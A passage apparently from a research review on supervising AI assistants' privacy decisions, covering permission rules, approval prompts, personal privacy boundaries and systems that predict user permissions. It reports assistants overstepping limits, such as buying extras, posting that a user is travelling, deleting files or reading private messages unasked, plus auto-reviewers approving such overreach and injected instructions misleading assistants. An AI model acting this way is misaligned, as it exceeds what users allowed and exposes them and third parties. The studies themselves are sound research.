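Ordinary users often can't tell much about what an assistant's tool will do from its technical name, so Yan wrote the rules in terms of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, the user chooses "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never".

To connect these rules to real tools, Yan built a program that sits between the assistant and the services it uses:

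1. When the assistant connects to a service, a language model reads each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's own files and accounts.
3. When the assistant calls the tool, the program looks up the user's rules for those labels and lets the call through, asks the user or blocks it.
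4. If several rules apply, the most restrictive one wins. If no rule applies or the model is unsure of its labels, the program asks.

For instance, a tool that emails bank statements both sends information and accesses private data. If a user allows sending but has chosen "never" for private data, the tool would be blocked.

The labelling is good but not dependable. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model got the main action right 90% of the time and the full set of action labels right 69% of the time. In a simulation of "never" rules, the rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Asking the user about doubtful cases cut this to 11%. The test set was chosen to include ambiguous tools, so the error rate might be lower on ordinary ones.

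In the experiment with people, Yan fixed the category of every action beforehand instead of relying on this model, so the results show how people use rules when the labels are right.

### A day with eighteen actions

The 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. The assistant came up with these itself, with no attacker involved.

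One group of 34 people approved or refused every action. A second group of 44 had a model review the actions first. The model let eight through and referred ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began. Five harmless actions that fitted none of the categories ran without the user being asked.

| | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
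|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Standing rules took less time than approving every action, even with setup included, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so the other two designs did not block more overreach just because people refused everything.

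Yan first assigned people to groups at random but later recruited more for the rules group alone, which could have skewed the comparison. The gaps were larger in the original random sample, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 people in that sample had set rules.

### Why the rules stopped so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they often said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went through in the rules group, people had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

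This explains why the rules added little protection. They did worse than asking people to approve every action, which amounts to an "ask" rule for everything, because of how people answered. The rules group approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people asked about every action and 46.1% among those with automatic review. If the rules group had approved each action as often as people asked about every action, their rules would have blocked about 61% of overreach, slightly more than asking about everything did.

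The people who saw a given prompt may have been more permissive than the rest of the group, because anyone with a "never" rule covering it didn't see it. But that can't explain the whole group's lower blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that a request reaching them had passed some kind of check. Yan's data can't show whether either explanation is right.

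Some of the approvals were probably sensible. An action counted as overreach here if the user had not asked for it, but a user may still welcome such an action. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked to approve a call to the airport to confirm the flight did so. The prompt also showed the data, recipient or amount involved, so some approvals may have reflected an informed preference.

Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had answered two example questions in each category. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group who had answered "never" to an example later received a prompt about the matching overreach, and in 24 of them the person approved it. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or they may have approved without thinking about the prompt.

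### Stating a preference and committing to a rule

The example questions also show how reluctant people are to turn a preference into a rule. Someone may not want an assistant to read their messages to fill in some details, but choosing "never" for private information would also decide every later case, including ones they haven't thought of. Participants in the rules group gave the same firm answer, "do it automatically" or "never", to both examples in a category 22 times. They chose the matching rule only half the time, and nearly always chose "ask" otherwise.

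"Ask" was often reasonable. Spending, sending and deleting each included both necessary actions and overreach, so either "allow" or "never" would have been wrong some of the time. For private information, "never" would have blocked both cases of overreach and nothing the day's tasks required, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known in advance that no task would require an action in this category.

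Yan concludes that "ask" protects users only as much as their later answers do, so it is not the neutral, cautious compromise it appears to be. The rules also brought outcomes no closer to people's earlier preferences than automatic review did.

Participants did not seem to notice the weaker protection. They reported feeling highly in control with all three designs, and the rules group was about as willing as the others to use its design with a real assistant. Yan did not measure trust directly, but people who feel just as much in control with a weaker safeguard have little reason to watch it more closely.

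### What the rules would do for messages

Only some of the overreach would have passed information to another person. The table shows the share of each group for whom each action went ahead. For the rules group, that share combines actions approved at a prompt with actions that ran under "allow", and can be calculated from the published totals.

| Action beyond the request | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
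|---|---|---|---|
| **Sending or publishing** | | | |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 94% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| **Private information** | | | |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |
| **Spending** | | | |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 57% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 57% |
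| **Deleting** | | | |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 63% |

The public post is the clearest unintended disclosure, since it could tell strangers that the user's home is empty. About half the rules group let the assistant publish it, more than twice the share among people who had to approve each action. Reading bank transactions or private messages gives the assistant information it may later repeat, though the reading itself is not a leak.

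None of the seven actions resembles John's weekly report, which revealed his job search to his manager. John wanted the report sent, but without that one fact. A rule about sending can't separate the fact from the message, because Yan's program labels the tool and does not read what each email contains. "Allow" would have sent the report as it stood. "Ask" would have returned John to reviewing drafts, which most people in the survey of 300 did poorly. "Never" would have stopped all his email. According to the published totals, only two people chose "never" for sending, and the rule blocked a dinner RSVP, a message to a roommate and a meeting invitation.

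To prevent unintended disclosure, a rule would have to name a recipient and a type of information, such as "never tell anyone at work about my health". Yan suggested narrower rules like this but did not test them. They would need software that reads each draft, and it would miss some sensitive details, as a sensitivity detector does. Users would also have to write more rules, and Yan's participants were already reluctant to commit themselves on four. That reluctance probably carries over to messages, but the percentages in the table are weak evidence of how often people would catch a stray fact in an email.

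### A better question when the rule is "ask"

Most rules led to a prompt, so the wording of the prompt matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions on 80 volunteers. In one scenario, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, and the assistant later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The auditor is an approved recipient, but the file contains the raw invoices.

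| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact action, file and recipient | 43.3% |
| The same, with the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step, from a log to a plain statement of the effect, may have helped, but the difference is too uncertain to rely on. People took about twice as long with the fullest prompt as with the shortest (33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

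In these scenarios, an attacker's planted instructions misled the assistant, but the user faces the same decision when the assistant errs by itself. John's prompt could have read, "This report tells Tom about your meetings with two other employers. You asked for a summary of your week's work." Like the "combined effect" in the test, that prompt depends on software correctly tracing where the information came from.

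### How often people approve prompts in real products

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts. Users of coding assistants can face hundreds, and most of the first-hand figures come from those products. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code mentioned earlier is close to the 93% that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had previously reported. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless.

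By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking for permission. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. For example, a rule that allows any command starting with "python" lets the assistant run whatever program it has just written. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same rule among a "sizable minority" of people using OpenAI's coding assistant inside the company.

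These professionals made their rules too broad, while Yan's participants made theirs too indecisive. Timing may explain part of the difference. Yan's participants chose "ask" before any prompts had interrupted them, whereas a coder usually writes an "allow" rule to make the prompts stop. In a longer experiment, participants might well have changed some of the 114 "ask" rules to "allow". Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is consistent with this. It reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%.

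Experienced users also interrupted the assistant more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which people can usually restore, but it is a poor way to supervise messages. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

People describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers suspect is too low. More than half (58.9%) said they would never give an assistant access to email or other personal information, a stricter limit than most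 of Yan's participants set.

Unclear prompts make the habit worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with assistants that handle files. In 80, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. People file these reports because something went wrong, so the numbers don't show how common either problem is.

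Automatic review avoids the fatigue but can misjudge what the user has consented to. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases of an assistant overstepping its instructions, the reviewing model let 17% through. In those cases, it usually detected the danger but treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. The model in Yan's experiment referred all seven cases of overreach to the user, but this was a very small test.

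### What firm rules can still do

Unlike a prompt, a "never" rule works as well on the hundredth action as on the first. In the experiment, the 16 "never" rules stopped 31 cases of overreach but also blocked 11 necessary actions. The ten rules that covered private information stopped 20 of those cases without blocking anything useful.

That clean record depends on what Yan counted as private information, though. The day's first task was to search the inbox for trip confirmations, which Yan placed outside that category. But Yan's labelling program classifies a tool by what it can do in general, and a tool that searches a mailbox handles personal communication. In a real product, "never" might therefore have blocked the search and left the assistant unable to plan the trip. The rule would need an exception for information the user has just asked the assistant to find.

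Standing rules also reduced prompts by about 40% compared with approving every action, and the time saved should grow with use. Each person spent roughly 31 seconds setting up the rules and about 98 seconds answering the remaining prompts, compared with 142 seconds for approving everything. If people kept their rules and behaved the same way on the second day, they would spend only the 98 seconds. Automatic review reduced prompts by a similar amount without any setup and blocked more overreach, so fewer prompts alone are not a strong reason to use rules.

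Better defaults might help, because people wouldn't have to take the step they avoided. Yan's screen had nothing selected in advance. Nobody has tested a default of "never" for private information, but if the screen had started with one and everyone had kept it, the rules group would have blocked about 54% of overreach instead of 39.6%, assuming nothing else changed. That would match automatic review but block less than approving every action.

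People tend to keep defaults. Most participants in *Users' Activity Logs* (2026), a study of the records that online services keep about their users, had left their default settings unchanged. But the paper also cites research in which people understood their privacy choices less well when the settings were already filled in. A protective default could therefore reduce disclosure while leaving users as mistaken about their assistant as Matt Robb was about Muse. A single default would also suit many people badly. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey of 203 people about what a future assistant might share with various apps, in which few requests got the same answer from everyone.

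Yan proposes showing people, before they choose a rule, some typical actions that the rule would make the assistant ask them about. The same preview could also list what the assistant would send without asking under "allow" and what it couldn't do under "never", so that people could judge a few concrete cases before choosing a rule that covers them all.

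## Finding where each person draws the line: nine versions of the same disclosure

Concrete cases can also show what a person would accept. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote nine versions of each disclosure and had people accept or reject all nine. The answers show the point at which a disclosure becomes unacceptable to each person, which the researchers call a personal privacy boundary. Three of the four researchers also ran the survey of 300.

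### From "a friend of mine" to "Emily"

The team took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, so each describes sharing that breaks a norm. OpenAI's o3 model wrote nine one-sentence messages for each scenario, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability, meaning how easily a reader could tell whom the message is about. In one scenario, Emily has survived violence by a partner, and a friend writes to someone they both know about her new daily routine. In shortened form, the messages are:

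| | Anonymous | Partly identifiable | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General** | A friend of mine has a healthier routine now | Our close friend has a healthier routine now | Emily has a healthier routine now |
| **Moderately detailed** | A friend of mine has taken up jogging, a support group and therapy | Our close friend has taken up jogging, a support group and therapy | Emily has taken up jogging, a support group and therapy |
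| **Very detailed** | A friend of mine jogs in the park every morning, went to Haven of Hope and has started therapy | Our close friend jogs in the park every morning, went to Haven of Hope and has started therapy | Emily jogs in the park every morning, went to Haven of Hope and has started therapy |

In August 2025, 169 people in the United States judged about ten scenarios each. They answered yes or no to whether they would feel comfortable with each message. Each person kept the role of sender, recipient or data subject throughout. Some imagined that the sender wrote the message, and others that the sender's assistant wrote and sent it automatically. Senders shared their own information in 20 of the 60 scenarios and someone else's in the other 40.

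The survey highlighted the details and identifiers in each message. Nobody told people what might follow from a disclosure, but they could see what they were accepting, so their answers are closer to informed preferences than the draft choices in the survey of 300.

The levels describe the text, regardless of what a particular reader already knows. One of the researchers checked the messages from 15 scenarios and found that they nearly always had the intended levels. But an assistant that removed only Emily's name would have protected her very little, because someone who knows her might well recognise her as the friend who goes to Haven of Hope, and would then know where to find her every morning.

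### Most answers lie between yes and no

The study produced 1,650 boundaries, each made up of one person's nine answers about one scenario. In 72.1% of them, the person accepted some versions and rejected others. People accepted all nine versions in 15.0% of cases and rejected all nine in 12.8%. A setting that could only share or withhold all nine would therefore have been wrong about at least one version in nearly three quarters of cases.

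That figure probably overstates how finely people draw their lines. The nine messages range from revealing almost nothing to revealing everything, and even a strict person might accept "a friend of mine has a healthier routine now" because it reveals so little. Careless answers also raise the figure. Someone who accepted or rejected each message at random with equal odds would give all nine the same answer only once in 256 tries, so they would nearly always appear to have a nuanced view. The researchers did exclude 11 people who failed an attention check and two who answered implausibly fast.

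The conclusion still holds, because acceptance fell in a sensible order. Both more detail and more identifying information lowered it. Names mattered most in messages about other people. The researchers estimated that people accepted about 72% of the anonymous versions but only 15% to 25% of the named ones, depending on how much privacy they generally wanted. Extra detail made less difference once a message included someone's name, since few people accepted it anyway.

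An assistant can leave out a person's name when the message works without it, as when a user asks a group for advice on supporting a friend. But much ordinary correspondence needs the name. If a client is expecting Tom, Nora's assistant can hardly say that "a colleague" is away. It can only share less detail, by writing "Tom is off this week" without mentioning his separation.

### How far two people agree

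To compare boundaries, Guo and colleagues counted matching answers:

agreement = messages that got the same answer both times ÷ 9

Suppose Ana accepts the three anonymous messages about Emily and the general one about "our close friend", while Ben accepts only the three general messages. They give the same answer on six of the nine messages, accepting two and rejecting four, so their agreement is 6 ÷ 9, or 0.67. This score makes them look similar, even though Ana cares mainly about the name and Ben about the details.

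Two people who judged the same scenario, in the same role and with the same kind of sender, had an average agreement of 0.59. One person's answers across different scenarios had an average agreement of 0.64.

Coin tossing would give 0.50, but that is too low a bar. Nearly everyone accepts anonymous messages more readily than named ones, and this shared habit makes strangers agree even if they have nothing else in common. The published acceptance rates allow a rough estimate for messages about other people. If two people answer independently, with a 72% chance of accepting an anonymous message, 20% for a named one and about 50% in between, the chance that they match is:

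- **Anonymous:** 0.72² + 0.28² ≈ 0.60
- **Partly identifiable:** 0.50² + 0.50² = 0.50
- **Named:** 0.20² + 0.80² = 0.68

The average is 0.59, the same as the agreement Guo and colleagues observed. The true chance level is probably a few points lower, because these rates describe a typical participant and the real averages are less extreme. Still, two people facing the same scenario agreed little more than we would expect from the general dislike of names.

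The 0.64 within a person is clearly but only slightly above chance. In the researchers' statistical models, permissiveness varied roughly twice as much between people as between scenarios. Guo and colleagues stress that a fixed profile can't capture someone's boundaries, and they are right about the profiles they tested. Age and attitudes toward AI did not reliably predict what people accepted, and a strong need for privacy mainly made people stricter about names. A person's earlier answers seem more informative than any of these traits.

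People agree much more when the question is about norms. In *PrivacyAlign*, 599 annotators marked whether an assistant's message leaked sensitive information, and pairs of them agreed 78.4% of the time, compared with about 51% by chance. Their cases were easier because the researchers kept a pair of messages only if three language models all found a leak in at least one of the two. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that people who agree on what is improper can differ widely in what they would personally tolerate.

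Some of that difference may be noise. Nobody in Guo's study judged the same scenario twice, so the data can't distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in each person's own answers.

### What changes when an assistant does the sharing

People did not clearly reject disclosure just because an assistant was doing it. Overall acceptance of messages about others was almost the same whoever wrote them. Overall acceptance of messages about the sender was lower when an assistant wrote them, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so a moderate overall reluctance remains possible for those messages.

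The clear change was in how people treated identifiers. The study's regression gives the effect on the odds of acceptance, meaning the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. For a typical participant in the sender's role, going from an anonymous message to a named one had this effect:

| Whose information | The sender writes | The assistant writes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's | Odds divided by 9 | Odds divided by 19 |
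| The sender's own | No clear change | Odds divided by 3.4 |

Suppose 70% of people would accept a message about a friend that leaves out the friend's name. If the message included the name, about 21% would accept it from a human sender and about 11% from an assistant. There was no comparable change for the level of detail.

The shift was strongest among recipients, who neither choose nor control the assistant. When an assistant wrote the message, they accepted messages that named the sender 28 to 30 percentage points less often, and messages that named someone else 13 to 15 points less often. They accepted detailed messages about an anonymous person about 15 points more often. Data subjects showed no significant shift on any version.

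These results are less certain than their statistics imply. Each combination of role and sender had only about 28 people, and the comparison of percentages treated scenarios as independent, so a few unusually strict people in one group could have shifted all its scenarios together. The regression accounts for differences in how permissive people are overall, but not in how sensitive they are to names.

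The wording of the messages may also explain the results for the sender's own information. A named version might begin "Jane here", and an assistant that writes this is posing as Jane. People may have objected to the impersonation more than to the disclosure. The anonymous versions instead hid that the experience was the sender's own. One attributed it to "some Wikipedia editors", which would mislead a friend if Jane's assistant sent it from her account.

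Survey participants were also told that the assistant would share the information "automatically". Someone who said no may have been objecting to a message they couldn't review first, and might have accepted the same words after seeing a draft. People who viewed AI favorably were no more willing to let an assistant share information, which suggests that users' enthusiasm for a product is a poor guide to what they would let it reveal.

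Guo and colleagues want assistants to make their involvement visible, so that recipients and data subjects can judge a message with that in mind. That seems fair to them, but an email footer saying an assistant wrote the text would come too late for anyone named in the email.

### The interests of the person in the message

In the 40 scenarios about other people, data subjects accepted about as many messages as senders did and reacted to names in the same way, even though subjects bear the consequences of sharing. Recipients minded names less. Including a name divided a recipient's odds of accepting a message by about 4, compared with 9 for a sender. When senders wrote about themselves, recipients also minded detail less than the senders did.

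This is more encouraging than the survey of 300, in which people tended to rate other people's information as less harmful to disclose than their own. But similar averages don't mean that a particular sender and subject agree. Emily's friend may be strict about other things and relaxed about therapy. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. And because everyone was imagining their role, people who pictured themselves as a careful friend may be less careful with real gossip.

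An assistant can protect the people in a message only if it notices them. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on interdependent privacy, where one person's privacy depends on what others share. For example, a recording used for automatic meeting notes contains what every participant said, and some may never have agreed to let software process it. The researchers generated 97 scenarios and put nine questions about each to eight open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

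Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. They were worse at identifying who the others were. The best model did so about 80% of the time, and the rest less than about 74%. The two largest Qwen models correctly judged the sharing inappropriate in 91% to 96% of cases but identified the other people affected in only 61% to 73%. A model can therefore flag a message as inappropriate without identifying whom it would hurt. That is enough to withhold the message, but to fix Nora's email, an assistant has to recognise that one clause is about Tom.

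Even the high scores should be read with caution. Every scenario involved information that was shared inappropriately, so a model that always answered "yes, it is shared" and "no, it is inappropriate" would have got both questions right every time. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. They also only answered questions rather than acting for a user, and models in PrivacyLens often leaked information they had just called unacceptable to share.

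Guo and colleagues argue that users should not have the only say when a message concerns someone else, particularly if the stakes are high. One strict alternative would be to send only what both the sender and the subject accept. If each accepts a named message one time in five, and they agree no better than chance, both would accept it one time in 25. Both would accept an anonymous message about half the time. Leaving out names would therefore settle many conflicts without anyone having to choose whose preference to follow.

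When the name has to stay in, asking the person named is often the decent thing, as a friend would. But an assistant can't write to everyone its user mentions, and asking might reveal what the user planned to say. The user can at least tell the assistant what that person is known to want. Without that information, the social norm is a better guide than the user's own comfort, as Zhang and colleagues concluded.

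Withholding information can also hurt the person it is about. In one of the 60 scenarios, a colleague tells the whole office that a coworker has coeliac disease. The coworker might be embarrassed, or might be glad to finally get a safe lunch. An assistant could arrange that lunch without revealing the diagnosis by asking the organiser for a gluten-free meal.

### Reasons that a yes or no leaves out

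That request doesn't fit on the grid, because it can name the coworker and describe the meal exactly without stating the illness. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) found in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* that disabled people often divide information this way. The researchers interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

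The researchers asked participants if they had ever mentioned their disability to an assistant, and half of them began their answer with an instruction they had given it. A blind participant tells the assistant only that they use a screen reader and want no stray asterisks. A wheelchair user asks for accessible outings but has never named the underlying condition to the assistant or to their employer. Others gave a diagnosis when their question was medical, or when they expected the assistant to infer many needs from it. Assistants sometimes failed to do this, and one warned someone who can't stand not to stand up too quickly.

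Participants also had different recipients in mind. Six thought mainly of the assistant itself. They felt that it needed the facts and wouldn't judge them, and they found it easier to tell than people. One of the six had told drivers about being blind, and the drivers had cancelled the ride. Three participants thought mainly of the company that stores the data, and told the assistant less than they would tell a person they trusted. One of these three said they could be careful because they had a sighted spouse and a paid interpreting service. Another participant used ChatGPT without an account because they feared the assistant itself would judge who they were.

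Several of these people would answer no in a survey, but they need different remedies. Processing data on the user's own device would help someone who distrusts the company, but not someone who fears a hurtful answer. A yes is also ambiguous, because the person may have no other way to get help.

The answers are further complicated when assistants remember what people tell them. Seven participants were glad that assistants remembered their needs, because they didn't have to explain them again. But assistants also brought up remembered facts where they didn't belong. After one participant mentioned the caregivers who help in the morning, the assistant recommended that caregivers loosen the cap on every bottle of water. Taheri, who is disabled and conducted the interviews, told an assistant her typing speed, and it later included this in unrelated emails. This was a minor unintended disclosure,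 though she may have been right to tell the assistant in the first place.

Eight participants discussed a control that would let users choose, for each message, whether the assistant should remember it, and four rejected the idea. One explained that relevance becomes clear only later, saying "I can't define that." A boundary stated in advance has the same weakness. Participants judged the reuse of a fact by whether it was relevant to the new task, and one also wanted the assistant to say where the information came from and why it was bringing that fact up.

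Such an explanation would also help with trust. One participant learned only during the interview that assistants keep memories, so their earlier view of the risk can't have accounted for this. The study covered 12 people, several of whom worked in technology, so it can't show how common any of these reasons are. It also concerns what people tell an assistant, and some might draw the line elsewhere for what the assistant tells others.

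### What an assistant should assume before it knows

Few users will rate nine versions of a message, so an assistant needs a default. Researchers disagree about whether the default should follow general norms, the user's observed behaviour or the user's informed preferences.

The best argument for norms is that they protect people who aren't part of the conversation. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue that survey preferences are not norms, because privacy serves a collective good that individual preferences may not reflect. Emily's safety shouldn't depend on whether her friend is relaxed about gossip. Norms also guide an assistant before it has learned anything about its user.

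But norms can be unjust, as Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept, quoting Nissenbaum's warning that they may reflect "oppressive victories of some interests over others". One of the disabled participants, an author proud of being disabled, would gain nothing from an assistant that deleted multiple sclerosis from their biography because health is supposed to be private. The theory's remedy is to examine whom a norm serves. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu envisage researchers, officials and industry deliberating about this, but that can't be done before each email is sent. Ganesh and colleagues add that tools with fixed norms adapt poorly as social expectations change. Norms also overlook individual worries. In the survey of 300 people, 64 objected to details that were not on the norm-based list.

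Observed behaviour is an attractive source of evidence about preferences because the assistant already has it. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), a philosophical account of what AI systems might be aligned with, notes that such data is accessible and that economists have long studied how to interpret it. Asking people for rules may not work because, as *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (2025) points out, they may be unable to spell out their preferences, but years of sent mail show what they tell their boss.

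Behaviour also reflects things other than preference. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a gift card experiment in which the default largely decided the outcome. Few people paid for privacy when tracking was the default, and few accepted money to give up privacy when it was the default. An assistant that learned from either group would mistake the effect of the default for a preference.

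People also sometimes behave badly, and an assistant that copied them would do the same. In the survey of 300, one participant playing the therapist published the patient's name and falsified how long the patient had been sober, to make the treatment look better. Old emails may also contain more than users would let an assistant send for them, since Guo's results show that people tolerate names less when an assistant does the sharing.

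Informed preferences avoid much of this, but Zhang and colleagues, who favour them, concede that collecting them takes effort and can exhaust users. They suggest reminders about norms and occasional reviews of past or simulated messages, which would spread the work out. Guo's method is fairly quick, collecting roughly 90 judgements in 12 minutes, but it covers only ten situations.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises a deeper objection, which is that people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those things and a poor target in themselves. The disability interviews support this, since the same answer could come from distrust of a company or fear of being judged. Even well-informed users aren't entitled to give away someone else's secret. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) argues more generally that there must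 be limits on what users can have an AI system do to people who don't use it.

Much of the dispute disappears once it is clear whose information is at stake. The assistant should follow the norm and anything it knows of Tom's wishes, and leave out his separation even if Nora wouldn't mind sharing it. For Nora's hospital scan, the norm is only a sensible starting point. Leaving the scan out does little harm because she can mention it later, but she can't take it back once the client has read it. If she has seen what the email would reveal and is happy for him to know, the assistant should follow her preference instead of the norm. Her past behaviour is most useful for deciding when to ask. If she has often told this client about her health, the assistant could ask once whether it may do the same.

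## Predicting what a user would allow from earlier choices

Several research teams want software to predict what a user would allow from that user's earlier choices, and to ask only when the prediction is uncertain. This could spare users constant prompts and the need to write the sweeping rules that Yan's participants were reluctant to write.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a permission assistant of this kind, described in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They developed and tested it with answers from the survey of 203 people in the United States mentioned earlier, in which few requests got the same answer from everyone.

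### One user's history and other people's choices

Participants imagined that they were living in 2049 and training a personal assistant called Mira. They read requests that a user might make, such as planning a weekend in San Francisco, and a list of the data Mira wanted to use or pass to an app. For each item, such as the trip dates for a weather app, they chose one of four answers:

- Always share it
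- Share it now, but check again in future
- Withhold it now, but check again in future
- Never share it

The requests covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and a notice warned participants that this could happen.

The permission assistant predicts a user's answers from two sources. One is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which takes a list of the user's earlier decisions and a short description of the user's age range, education, gender, experience with AI and attitude to privacy. The model predicts whether the user would share the next item and outputs a confidence level for that prediction.

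The other source is collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend what customers with similar tastes have bought. It uses a table with a row for each user and a column for each type of data in each setting. Most cells are empty because nobody answers every question, so the software predicts the missing answers from those of users who have answered similarly. If people who usually answer as Nora does have refused to give a tax app their Social Security number, it predicts that she would refuse too. The assistant gives the language model only the more reliable predictions, which cover 35% of requests, as extra examples.

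The language model and collaborative filtering together predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. The language model alone predicted 84.4% correctly and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%, so each was nearly as accurate alone as in combination. Software that approved everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, because that is how often people said yes.

Predictions based only on the description of the user were 66.9% accurate. This was slightly worse than approving every request, although the assistant would share much less against people's wishes. Adding the user's decisions on one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7%.

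### About three mistakes a day

An accuracy of 85.1% sounds high, but an assistant makes many decisions. Suppose a user's assistant makes 20 a day, and the user would allow 69.3% of them and refuse 30.7%, as in the test. The permission assistant wrongly shared 15.2% of what people wanted to withhold and wrongly refused 14.8% of what they would have shared. The expected errors are:

wrongful sharing = 20 × 0.307 × 0.152 ≈ 0.9 a day

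wrongful refusal = 20 × 0.693 × 0.148 ≈ 2.1 a day

The user would have nearly one unwanted disclosure a day. Approving everything would cause about six a day, so the assistant would prevent most of them, but it would also make two needless refusals.

Wu and colleagues also tested an assistant that decides only when it is highly confident. Its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of cases. It would make about five of the 20 daily decisions and get one wrong every three or four days. The user would still have to make the other 15.

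Results for individual users varied widely around these averages. For 37.2% of users, the assistant never shared anything against their wishes. For the 20% of users whose choices it predicted worst, its accuracy averaged 69.7%, about the same as approving everything. It was right only 49% of the time about one user, who readily shared data about travel, health and the home but not about shopping, money or social life. How much a user should trust the assistant therefore depends on how well it predicts that user's choices, which an overall average doesn't show.

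Users may also learn the wrong lesson from experience. A wrongful refusal is easy to notice because the task stalls or the assistant asks a question, but the person whose data was wrongly disclosed usually doesn't notice. Someone who sees two refusals a day and no leaks will probably conclude that the assistant is too strict and loosen its restrictions. If the software learns from users' corrections, it will receive far more of them about refusals than about disclosures.

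The test was easy in some ways. Wu and colleagues scored only the answers "always share" and "never share", because only these settled what the assistant should do in future. On average, people gave such firm answers for about 45% of the data a task needed, and wanted to be asked again about the rest. If an assistant decided 20 requests like those in the survey, it would therefore make about 11 decisions that its user had wanted to make. Participants also gave all their answers in one sitting of about 18 minutes. In entertainment and home control, about 85% of them allowed everything or refused everything, which software can predict without any model of their views on privacy.

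For messages, the larger gap is that this assistant, like Yan's rules, decides about types of data and apps, not about what an email contains. Even if it correctly predicted that Nora would always share her calendar details, the email to her client could still mention the hospital scan.

### When an earlier decision settles the answer

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* describes a more cautious system called ARIEL, which decides only if an earlier decision implies the answer. Suppose Nora once let her bank have her full Social Security number so she could open an account. If the bank now asks for part of the number for the same purpose, ARIEL approves the request, because someone who accepted the larger disclosure has no obvious reason to refuse the smaller one.

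The system reaches such a decision in five steps:

1. In advance, a language model ranks the possible values of each element of an information flow. It ranks types of data by sensitivity, recipients by how much the user trusts them, senders by their authority to share, and conditions by how well they protect the user. It relies on the user's earlier decisions and fills the gaps with general norms.
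2. When a request arrives, the software finds earlier requests that differ from it in no more than one element.
3. The language model places the two differing values in the ranking.
4. Fixed rules decide whether the earlier answer carries over. A yes covers anything equally or less risky, and a no covers anything equally or more risky.
5. If several earlier decisions apply, the majority wins. If there is a tie, or none applies, the system asks the user.

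For the bank, the rules work out like this:

| Nora's earlier decision | New request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed the full number | Part of the number | Allow |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Refuse |
| Allowed part of the number | The full number | Ask Nora |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Ask Nora |

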